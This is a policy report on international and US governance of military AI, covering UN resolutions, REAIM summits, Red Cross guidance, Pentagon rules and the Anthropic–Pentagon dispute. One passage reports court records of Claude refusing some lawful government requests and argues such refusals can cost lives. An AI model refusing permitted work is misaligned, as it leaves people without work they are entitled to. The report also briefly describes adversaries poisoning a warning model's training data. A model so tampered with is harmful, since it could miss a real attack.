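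The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as resolution 80/23, contains four decisions:

- It demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.
- It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming this control, and confirming that their systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.
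- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing disarmament forums.
- It puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

The demand goes further than the Biden–Xi understanding because it applies to whole systems, including those that produce warnings. In the preamble, the Assembly also expresses concern that AI could distort the conditions in which leaders decide and give them less time. It lists hallucinations and automation bias among the possible causes of an accidental nuclear launch. The preamble quotes the broad 2022 wording but credits it only to Britain and France. It cites the United States for the narrower wording agreed with China, although the United States had also agreed to the broad wording.

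General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, so "demands" is stronger than its legal effect.

*A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that the committee approved the text on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The Central African Republic joined the opponents, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

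None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the demand. Six voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

### Why the nuclear states refused

None of the opponents argued that machines should launch nuclear weapons. Some of their reasons appear in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, and others appear in UN transcripts, including *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

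| State | Vote | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Premature; mainly a matter for nuclear-armed states; no agreed definition of AI or human control |
| United States, Britain, France | Against | Leaves out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command systems |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers' |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Ignores AI risks outside command systems, and differences between nuclear states |
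| Japan | Abstained | Needs a better balance between risks and opportunities |
| Australia | For | Sends a useful signal, but should say more about opportunities |
| Switzerland | For | Raises legitimate concerns, but is vague on human control and follow-up |
| Egypt | For | Supports the aim, but regrets how much the sponsors gave up to win votes |

Israel and North Korea spent their time on the day before the vote explaining their positions on other nuclear resolutions.

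Russia is right that the resolution leaves its main terms undefined. RSIS, which welcomes the resolution, concedes that states still have to define control and oversight. Under a loose definition, a president who spends one minute approving a plan written by software would count as having kept control. But the lack of an agreed definition of AI is a weaker reason to vote against the resolution. A government doesn't need to decide which programs count as AI before promising that an officer will examine the original sensor data behind every warning.

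Moscow's view that nuclear-armed states should discuss AI in nuclear decisions mainly among themselves makes some practical sense, since only they know how their systems work. But the fallout from a mistaken launch would spread beyond their borders, so every other country has reason to ask what safeguards exist.

France gave its *Explanation of vote* (2025) on behalf of Britain and the United States as well, and RSIS summarises the three countries' complaint as being that the resolution leaves out AI's benefits. The preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and doesn't address whether AI might make a warning system safer. Switzerland made much the same criticism and still voted in favour, so the omission did not force anyone to vote no. The three governments had already promised most of what the resolution demands. RSIS suggests that they wanted to keep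 even a non-binding text from creating expectations about how they run their nuclear forces, which seems a likelier explanation than any objection to human control.

Switzerland also thought the passage about malfunction and intrusion confused the general weaknesses of computers with those specific to AI. Hackers could attack a nuclear command network that contained no AI, and a government that promised only to restrict AI might leave this weakness in place. Egypt thought the text did not go far enough and wanted states to examine AI across the whole life cycle of nuclear weapons.

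### The debate in 2026

The resolution guaranteed further discussion in autumn 2026. India, which had abstained the year before, told the First Committee on 19 October that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India also acknowledged "real questions" about AI in nuclear command and control. Like Biden and Xi, India endorsed human control of the decision but did not address the warning.

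The American position had changed little by that session. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the United States did not consider the UN the right place to debate "superintelligence" in the military domain. The committee had begun voting by 27 October, when it adopted a Japanese text on abolishing nuclear weapons. Press reports from the session do not mention a vote on a successor to resolution 80/23, so it is unclear whether the committee held one.

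Other forums made little progress. Resolution 80/23 had asked meetings of treaty members to develop common understandings, but the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In December, 75 states called at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons for those weapons to stay fully under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

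### Could AI give a president more time?

The argument that AI could make nuclear decisions safer deserves more attention than resolution 80/23 gave it. The time a president has to decide before a missile lands is roughly

decision time = flight time − time to detect and assess − time to send the order and launch

As an illustration, suppose a missile would arrive in 30 minutes. If detection and assessment took 8 minutes and sending the order and launching took 7, the president would have 15 minutes to decide. Software that cut detection and assessment to 4 minutes would give him 19. If a submarine-launched missile would arrive in 12 minutes, the original process would leave him no time to decide, and the faster one would leave him one minute.

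Those extra minutes are useful only if the president can use them for the decision. Commanders might use them to ask for a later, more detailed assessment, which could be good, or planners might come to expect an earlier answer. An enemy that believed American leaders could respond sooner might also feel pressure to strike faster. RSIS warns that AI's speed could leave less time for deliberation and diplomacy, and the Assembly shared that concern.

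A president can gain much more time by not trying to launch before the missile lands. The United States keeps submarines at sea that could retaliate after an attack, so he could wait to see whether anything explodes and still have forces left. The formula would then no longer limit him. The main drawback is that land-based missiles might be destroyed in their silos. Whether to accept that risk is a policy decision that better software would not settle.

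AI might also make the warning itself more accurate. It could compare many more sensors than a tired officer can, detect unusual readings from one of them, and keep checking for known causes of false alarms. Some of this can be done without AI, as when the Soviet Union, after 1983, could guard against reflected sunlight by checking its satellites against one another from different angles. Most peacetime alarms would still be false because real attacks are so rare, as in the earlier calculation.

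Real data for training and testing software is also scarce in the nuclear domain, as RSIS points out. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the model misses a particular kind of attack, and the tampering might go unnoticed until that attack came. The secrecy that protects these systems makes outside checks difficult. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that former military officials are among those who fear that corrupted data could lead to a hasty or misguided launch.

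These risks depend on what the software is used for. Software that finds a failing radio link or a network intruder can help without assessing an enemy's intentions, and engineers can often check whether it was right. Giving a president a single figure for the chance of attack is much more dangerous, because the president would have no time to find out how the software produced it and strong reason to give it weight.

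One sensible use of AI would be to look for reasons to doubt an alarm raised by sensors. If the AI wrongly cast doubt on a real attack, a president with submarines at sea would lose time and perhaps some missiles but could still retaliate, whereas if it wrongly confirmed a false alarm, he might start a nuclear war. Officers would still need to see the original sensor data, in case an enemy had manipulated the program into dismissing a real attack.

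That reasoning is less reassuring for a country whose small arsenal might be destroyed in a first strike. Its leaders have more to lose by waiting and may want software that confirms an attack as early as possible. Pakistan's complaint that the resolution ignored differences between nuclear states is relevant here because the country most tempted to trust a fast warning may also have the fewest sensors to check it against.

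## What have states and international bodies asked for?

Except on nuclear weapons, governments have mostly asked one another to keep discussing military AI and to adopt their own safeguards. No treaty deals specifically with AI decision support, but the law of war applies to an attack whether or not a commander used software to plan it, and the UN Charter governs a decision to go to war regardless of what advice the government took.

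More specific requests have come from the UN General Assembly, summits of willing states, the Red Cross and talks on autonomous weapons. These requests differ in how far up the chain of command they apply. In the launcher war, an officer might use software that ranks launchers for attack, while the president might ask a language model whether to bomb the enemy's capital or offer terms. The table shows whether each request covers those two uses.

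| Request | Origin | Binding? | Software that ranks targets | Software that advises on war aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States | No | Covered | Covered in general terms |
| REAIM summit texts, 2023–2026 | Governments at the summits | No | Covered | Covered in general terms |
| Resolutions 79/239 and 80/58, and their 2026 successor | Netherlands and South Korea, through the General Assembly | No | A subject for talks | A subject for talks |
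| Resolution 80/23 | Mexico, through the General Assembly | No | Nuclear weapons only | Nuclear weapons only |
| Recommendations on decision support | International Committee of the Red Cross | No, but based on binding law | Covered | Not covered |
| Ban on AI in targeting | Discussed in Geneva, June 2026 | Yes, if states agreed a treaty | Covered | Not covered |
| Instrument on autonomous weapons | Parties to a 1980 weapons convention | Undecided | Not covered | Not covered |
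| Incident channel | United States and China | No | Unclear | Unclear |

The requests that plainly cover advice on war aims are all non-binding, and the proposals that might become binding cover only targeting or the weapon itself. In a conventional war, none of them would prevent a president from asking a model whether to widen the fighting, or require him to tell anyone that he had. Governments have been much more specific about nuclear weapons, in resolution 80/23 and the Biden–Xi understanding.

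### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

The US government itself made one of the broadest requests. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the Biden administration presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It opened a revised version to other governments that November, and more than 50 endorsed it, though China and Russia did not.

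The State Department said the declaration covers decision support for defence leaders at all levels as well as weapons. Governments that endorse it say they will test systems throughout their service life, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and guard against automation bias. That training is directly relevant to the Minab strike. Bloomberg's sources said afterwards that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. But the declaration provides for no inspections, and each government decides which uses are high-consequence. The February draft also repeated the broad 2022 promise on nuclear decisions, but the administration removed it before inviting endorsements.

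The meeting in The Hague was the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea led the series at first, and each summit has ended with a non-binding text on military AI in general.

| Summit | Outcome | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
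| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 | No | No |

Reuters counted 35 signatories among the 85 countries at A Coruña, Spain. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The principles they endorsed include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Ukraine was using much of this technology in a war and evidently did not expect the principles to handicap it, though that may be because they were not binding.

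Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both accepted it. The comparison fits some of the principles better than others. A longer review of each target may slow a headquarters down, while an enemy with no such rule would lose no time. The comparison fits testing before use less well, because an army that learns that snow confuses its launcher detector benefits even if the enemy never tests anything.

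### The first resolution and the Secretary-General's report

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. The First Committee approved their draft in November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it, and the United States voted in favour.

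The Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 79/239 that December. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and encouraged states to address the technology's opportunities and challenges. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. That focus mattered for decision support because diplomats in Geneva had been discussing those weapons for a decade and had no mandate to discuss much else.

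The Assembly listed several risks, including miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. These risks apply to strategic decisions at least as much as to single engagements. The Assembly gave them as reasons to study military AI, but it did not ask any government to keep software out of a decision on whether to fight.

António Guterres published the resulting report in June 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, their review of the year's diplomacy, that it was the first report by a Secretary-General on AI in the military domain. Guterres summarised states' submissions and set out existing proposals for rules and some possible next steps. The report is a good guide to what governments are willing to say in public about military AI, but a much weaker one to how their headquarters use it, since nobody checked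 the submissions against practice.

That September, South Korea convened a Security Council debate on AI in which about 80 states and observers took part. Guterres told the council that "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" and that humans must keep authority over life-and-death decisions, Klare reported. His wording would cover a decision to start a war as well as one to fire at a lorry, but he had no power to make it binding.

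### Resolution 80/58

The two sponsors returned in autumn 2025 with a draft that mainly added three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Dutch delegate recommended a gradual approach because some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out their national policies. "We do not presume a fixed endpoint," the delegate said, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record of the debate.

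Klare puts the committee's vote at 166 in favour, while Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* gives 163, both with 5 against and 5 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the text in December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, again with 5 abstentions.

According to the United Nations, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the text. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The American vote was the important change, because the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier.

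### Why Washington and Moscow voted alike

Resolution 80/58 provided for three days of talks that no government had to attend, and it did not restrict what armed forces could buy. The US delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", though it created no such regime itself.

The delegation, however, was warning about what such talks might lead to, and the sponsors had declined to specify that. The sponsors did go further in their next text, in 2026. A government that doesn't want talks to produce international rules has some reason to oppose the first meeting, but it also gives up the chance to argue against those rules during the talks.

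The American objection extends beyond weapons to civilian AI. In February 2026, 117 states voted for a UN scientific panel on AI that will study civilian uses, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. AP (2026) reported that the American counsellor Lauren Lovelace said "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and promised to work with "like-minded nations" instead. REAIM is roughly such a group, since it meets outside the UN and includes many American allies, but the United States declined to sign its principles at A Coruña, also in February.

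These statements concern who should write the rules. They do not dispute that people should exercise judgement over the use of force, a principle the Pentagon also holds. A government could accept every safeguard in resolution 80/58 and still object to discussing them at the UN.

Russia voted the same way for nearly opposite reasons. Its delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors were promoting "an exclusively Western approach" based on responsible use, and complained that terms such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy" do not come from the law of war. The delegate also called REAIM non-inclusive. REAIM's organisers had not invited Russia to the first summit.

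Russia also objected to applying human rights law to military AI and to giving companies and campaigners a role. It said the sponsors exaggerated the risks, because AI in weapon systems could make errors and miscalculations less likely.

Russia's objection to the vocabulary has some merit, because no treaty defines a "trustworthy" system and a commander who wanted to comply would have to guess what the word meant. But an army can define it in terms it can measure, such as how often its software mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher. The claim that AI reduces errors can also be tested by measurement, but the Russian delegate gave no figures.

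Belarus said the sponsors had not defined their key concepts. It wanted existing bodies to handle the subject, including the expert group on autonomous weapons. That group does not deal with software that only advises people, so sending the subject there would have excluded most of what the resolution covered. The UN Disarmament Commission, which both Belarus and Russia suggested, could discuss decision support, and Russia pointed out that this would cost nothing extra. But the Commission works by consensus, so any member could block its recommendations.

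Iran thought it premature to claim that international law fully applies to AI. Less than four months later, the strike on the school in Minab showed that Iran had little to gain from that argument. The UN fact-finding mission could fault the United States over the strike because the duty to verify targets already applied.

### Three days in Geneva

The exchange took place on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States, which runs Maven, did not attend.

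Experts described how armed forces use AI, and many delegates and campaigners then argued that it leaves less time for informed human judgement and makes unintended escalation and civilian deaths more likely. Automatic targeting and decision support are easily confused. Klare, for example, describes Maven as an automatic targeting system and mentions decision support separately, although officers use Maven to approve strikes and much of what it does is decision support.

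The proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information. A ban would be hard to apply. It would presumably cover both the model that detects a launcher in an image and the program that ranks it as a target. It might also cover software that compares a target list with recent satellite images, the kind of check that could have revealed the football pitch at Minab. Other governments would struggle to verify compliance, because the damage from a strike doesn't show whether a person or a program first noticed the target.

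Participants also considered a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions involved in killing people. Its scope would depend on the meaning of "involved". The pledge could cover only the final approval, which the Pentagon says people already give, or it could extend to software that chooses which artillery unit gets the next lorry of shells. Under either reading, it is unclear whether the pledge would apply to a president who asks a model whether to keep bombing.

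Exchanging information might be the easiest proposal to make useful, though it sounds like the weakest. Governments could share how often their reviewers catch planted errors or reject recommendations without revealing how to fool the sensors. Armies would still be reluctant to publish bad results, and it would be hard to tell if an army had published only its good ones.

The participants did not agree on any of these measures. Russia was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures", Klare writes, but most of those present thought further consultations would be useful. Song Si-Jin, the South Korean ambassador, suggested that states spend the following months preparing options for the General Assembly.

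### A structured dialogue

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third Dutch and South Korean text, with 171 states in favour. The text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. Nguyen (2026) reported the result for the South Korean government's website in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*.

Support in the committee grew from 165 votes to 171 in two years, while the request grew from a report to an informal exchange and then to a more regular dialogue. The sponsors have kept the support of nearly every government by asking for very little at a time, but those governments have not committed to changing how a military headquarters works. The dialogue will be more valuable if decision support has its own place on the agenda, since the better-known dispute over autonomous weapons could easily take up the time.

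The full Assembly voted on the committee's texts in early December. The final tally on military AI is unclear because press coverage of the day focused on other subjects, such as the Algerian text in Echorouk Online's *UN General Assembly Overwhelmingly Adopts Algeria’s Mediterranean Security Resolution*.

### What the Red Cross recommends

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and works in conflict zones, wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons. On decision support, its studies and its submission for the Secretary-General's report instead advise armed forces on how to follow the law they already accept.

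The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) mainly asks that software support people's decisions on the use of force without replacing them. Commanders may consult a program's estimate of civilian deaths but must still judge proportionality themselves. They and their staff therefore need to understand what data the program used and where it tends to fail, and to check its output against other sources. The ICRC accepts that such software can help protect civilians, for example by showing where they are, but warns that speed can cancel this benefit, so it wants commanders to be willing to slow the process down.

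This request deals more directly than any other with how an officer treats a recommendation on a screen. It also conflicts most with the Pentagon's reasons for buying the software. A staff under missile fire that cross-checks every enemy launcher before striking may let one escape, and may lose the base it was aimed at. The law requires only feasible checks, so the request applies most strongly to fixed sites that planners list in advance, as they did the school at Minab.

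The ICRC stays neutral on whether a war is justified so that it can reach victims on both sides. Its recommendations therefore deal with how forces attack and give no guidance to a president deciding whether to continue a war that his forces are fighting lawfully.

### Two more years on autonomous weapons

Binding rules are more likely for autonomous weapons than for any other part of military AI, but even there governments have put off the decision. They are negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's parties gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

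The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one government can block the rest. About 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on a Reuters report. In the General Assembly, a large majority can pass a resolution over American and Russian objections, but the resolution isn't binding.

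Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most AI advice to commanders, because the talks concern weapons that attack "without anyone having to approve the strike" (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

A treaty might even increase the use of decision support. Suppose a new rule forbids a government's munition from hunting for launchers by itself. The government could comply by having the munition send a picture to an operator, who presses a button to approve the strike. But if the operator has ten seconds and approves everything, any civilians nearby would be no safer. The drafters could guard against this by specifying what the operator must know and how much time he must have. Those standards might also influence how armies judge approval of other strikes, though they would not be binding for those strikes.

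### China, and a channel to Washington

China has asked for restraint in military AI since at least 2021, when it submitted a position paper urging major powers to be prudent and to keep weapons under human control. It neither opposed resolution 80/58 nor abstained on it. The Russian technology site CNews (2026) reported that at a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation on AI, while the American representative rejected global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view would help "some major powers" preserve their technological superiority.

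China has been less willing to sign specific texts. It joined the first REAIM declaration but not those of 2024 or 2026. When it calls for cooperation, it also demands access to technology, which US export controls restrict. In December 2026 the General Assembly again passed a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology, and China's foreign ministry used the occasion to criticise "technology barriers", China Radio International's Korean service (2026) reported. China may sincerely want limits on military AI and may also want them to slow the country ahead of it. Other governments can't tell which motive matters more, because China publishes little about the software its commanders use.

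The United States and China have since reached a narrower agreement. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with President Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The US government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

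An incident channel could help at the strategic level in a way that most of the other requests could not, although it does not restrict any system. If a software fault led one side to bomb the wrong site, a prompt call might persuade the other government that the strike was a mistake before its staff had finished recommending a response. That would work only if leaders used the channel before acting and believed what they heard. They would find the explanation hard to believe, because a government that hit the site deliberately could also blame its software. It is unclear whether the channel covers military decision support.

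### European governments and the global South

European governments broadly support talks on military AI and voluntary principles for its use, but they disagree about treaties. The Netherlands has led the UN resolutions with South Korea, and Britain, France and Germany signed at A Coruña. Austria, Belgium and Ireland went further on autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that these three countries, with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, proposed negotiations on binding rules before the November conference. The proposal did not cover decision support. On nuclear command, Britain and France sided with the United States against Mexico's text.

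States in the global South, a loose term for developing countries, are at least as divided. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained after the conference that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", and several Latin American governments want a treaty on the weapons soon. In the First Committee, Iran worried mainly that a few countries might monopolise the technology. Its delegate suspected that "responsible application" was a euphemism for restricting other countries.

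Many governments share the concern about monopoly. On 24 November 2026 the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, the Russian news site 72news (2026) reported. The draft supports a central role for the UN and wider access for developing countries, but explicitly excludes military uses. Russia wants the UN to have a central role in civilian AI, but its UN ambassador sees no reason for further limits on military AI.

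Many countries hope to buy a targeting platform but also expect a stronger neighbour to use one against them, so they gain both from fewer controls on sales and from limits on use. Rules like those the ICRC recommends would suit them better than export controls, because such rules restrict how far a military staff may rely on its software without restricting who may own it.

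## Which rules bind the Pentagon, and why has adoption outrun them?

The Pentagon must obey American statutes and the law of war, and its staff must follow orders from the president and the defence secretary. General Assembly resolutions do not bind it. The binding rules are most detailed for autonomous weapons and much less detailed for software that ranks targets. Hardly any of them deal with software that advises on whether to widen a war.

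### The rules now in force

The law of war covers attacks that software helped to plan. But the Pentagon reviews equipment for compliance with that law mainly when it buys weapons, and a program that only ranks targets is not a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want military lawyers to review decision support software as a "means or method of warfare", the legal term for what these reviews cover.

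Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reads this as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which need not mean manual control. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites her reading in its commentary on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need, but the act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

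None of this applies to software that only advises. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump issued in June 2026, requires an update by 3 September and a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update.

The department's 2020 ethical principles require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that staff understand how a system works and can audit it, and "governable" means that they can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply outside combat as well as in it, so a model that advised a general on war aims would have to meet them. But they set no threshold for compliance and no penalty for violations, so an official could decide that almost any system complies.

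Testing rules also suit weapons better than software that gives advice. Federal law requires operational testing, in which ordinary troops try a system in realistic conditions, before a major weapons programme enters full production. A language model has no equivalent production stage, and its developer may replace it several times a year. The 2026 act therefore required the Pentagon to write a standard assessment for AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028.

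A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. That threshold easily covers Maven but would exclude a tool used by 30 strategists. Basumallik and colleagues warn that it may leave out powerful systems that have few users but very serious uses. Systems used to advise a president or a combatant commander are likely to fall into that category.

Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. This wording prevents suppliers from forbidding uses that the law permits. Almost no law restricts AI advice on war aims, so the Pentagon can use a model bought on these terms for that purpose.

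| Rule | Who can change or waive it | Software that ranks targets | Software that advises on war aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | No US official acting alone | Covers the attack, whatever software staff used | Not covered |
| Directive 3000.09 | Defence secretary; deputy can waive reviews | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ethical principles, 2020 | Defence secretary | Covered in general terms | Covered in general terms |
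| Operational testing law | Congress | Only within a major programme | Unlikely to be covered |
| Model assessments, 2026 act | Congress | Due by January 2028 for major systems | Only with 500 users or more |
| "Any lawful use" clause | Defence secretary | Permitted | Permitted |

### Fewer testers and fewer reviewers

The Pentagon has also shrunk the offices that would apply these rules. In May 2025 Hegseth cut about half the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions. The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

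The Barrier Removal Board, set up under the January strategy, can waive testing requirements that come from department policy. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has cleared several more AI companies for its most secret networks without adding the people and facilities to evaluate their models. They expect this to slow adoption eventually, because operators who don't know when a model fails will stop trusting it and work around it.

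No public data show how many faults the smaller testing office has missed. Hegseth also cut the civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, and the effect of that is a little easier to see. No one from the teams reviewed the school in Minab, though a review might not have saved it. A 2022 plan had placed these specialists in the commands, where they gave commanders a source of information outside the targeting database, which officers need as a check when software has drawn up the target list.

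### The dispute with Anthropic

Some limits on military AI came from a supplier. Anthropic, which develops Claude, held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that such surveillance threatened privacy and that current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without people.

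The Pentagon wanted to be able to put the model to any lawful use, and it objected to more than those two limits. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on a conservative website, says court records describe Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence. Officials argued that a commander could not be sure the model would carry out a lawful task when needed. A later disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad added to their concern.

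Each side blamed the other when the talks failed. Anthropic said the Pentagon's compromise wording came with legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will". Hegseth called the company's position "fundamentally incompatible with American principles", Lee reported. On 3 March 2026 he formally declared that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", a label the government usually applies to foreign adversaries. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

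Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She found that honest enforcement of contract terms did not fit that definition. She also concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

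On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, and that its motive did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not a supply-chain risk under the law. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The California ruling still stands, but the National Law Review advises contractors that the government may still make them stop using Claude in federal work.

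Neither of Anthropic's limits concerned decision support. Central Command reportedly used Claude through Maven during the first strikes on Iran. Even if Anthropic had won completely, commanders and planners could still have used Claude for advice at every level, including on whether to bomb Tehran.

The reported refusals matter more for decision support than the two limits do. If an intelligence officer cannot get a summary of an intercepted threat during a crisis, the officer loses time, and people may die because of the delay. The Pentagon is right to want to know in advance what a model will refuse, and it can find out through testing.

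The Pentagon also has a good argument that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful missions to carry out. But requiring missions to be lawful restrains very little where Congress has passed few laws. A private contract is a poor place to set national policy on autonomous weapons, though for a while this one set firmer limits than federal statutes did.

Other companies took over the work. Lee lists the agreements the Pentagon announced on 1 May with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Little is known about most of the terms. OpenAI published part of an agreement it had reached in February, which allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, or make other important decisions that those rules reserve for people.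 These limits would loosen if the Pentagon relaxed its policy, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. OpenAI's terms also allow its models to advise on any decision that a person then makes.

### What Congress has proposed

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, announced in March 2026, closely resembles Anthropic's demands. It would require a person to decide when and how to launch autonomous weapons, forbid the Pentagon to use AI for mass surveillance, and reserve nuclear decisions for the president. None of these provisions would limit software that recommends a strike or a ceasefire.

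The House version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 goes further on decision support than any rule now in force. It would require the Pentagon to set policy for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The text lists operational planning, target development, matching weapons to targets and recommending engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change".

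That wording would cover Maven's target lists and a campaign plan drafted by Thunderforge. "Operational" seems to mean anything to do with military operations, since the list includes single engagements. The provision would probably not cover a model that advised the president on whether to accept an enemy's terms, because it governs the Pentagon's policies on using force. The Pentagon would have a year to comply and would have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The bill also calls for a framework to bring new AI models into service quickly, as JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports.

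The Senate committee's version has more detailed safeguards. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would keep a central repository of failures and near misses. The text would also require the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it would assign much of the testing to the office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut. It would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on that use in a separate bill, the Arms Control Association notes.

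Much of the Senate language comes from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The version on Coons's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have officials sort weapons and supporting AI by how much human judgement each needs. It would divide weapons into two levels based on the danger to life if they failed. That kind of test is harder to apply to AI that gives advice, because a misleading briefing harms nobody until someone acts on it.

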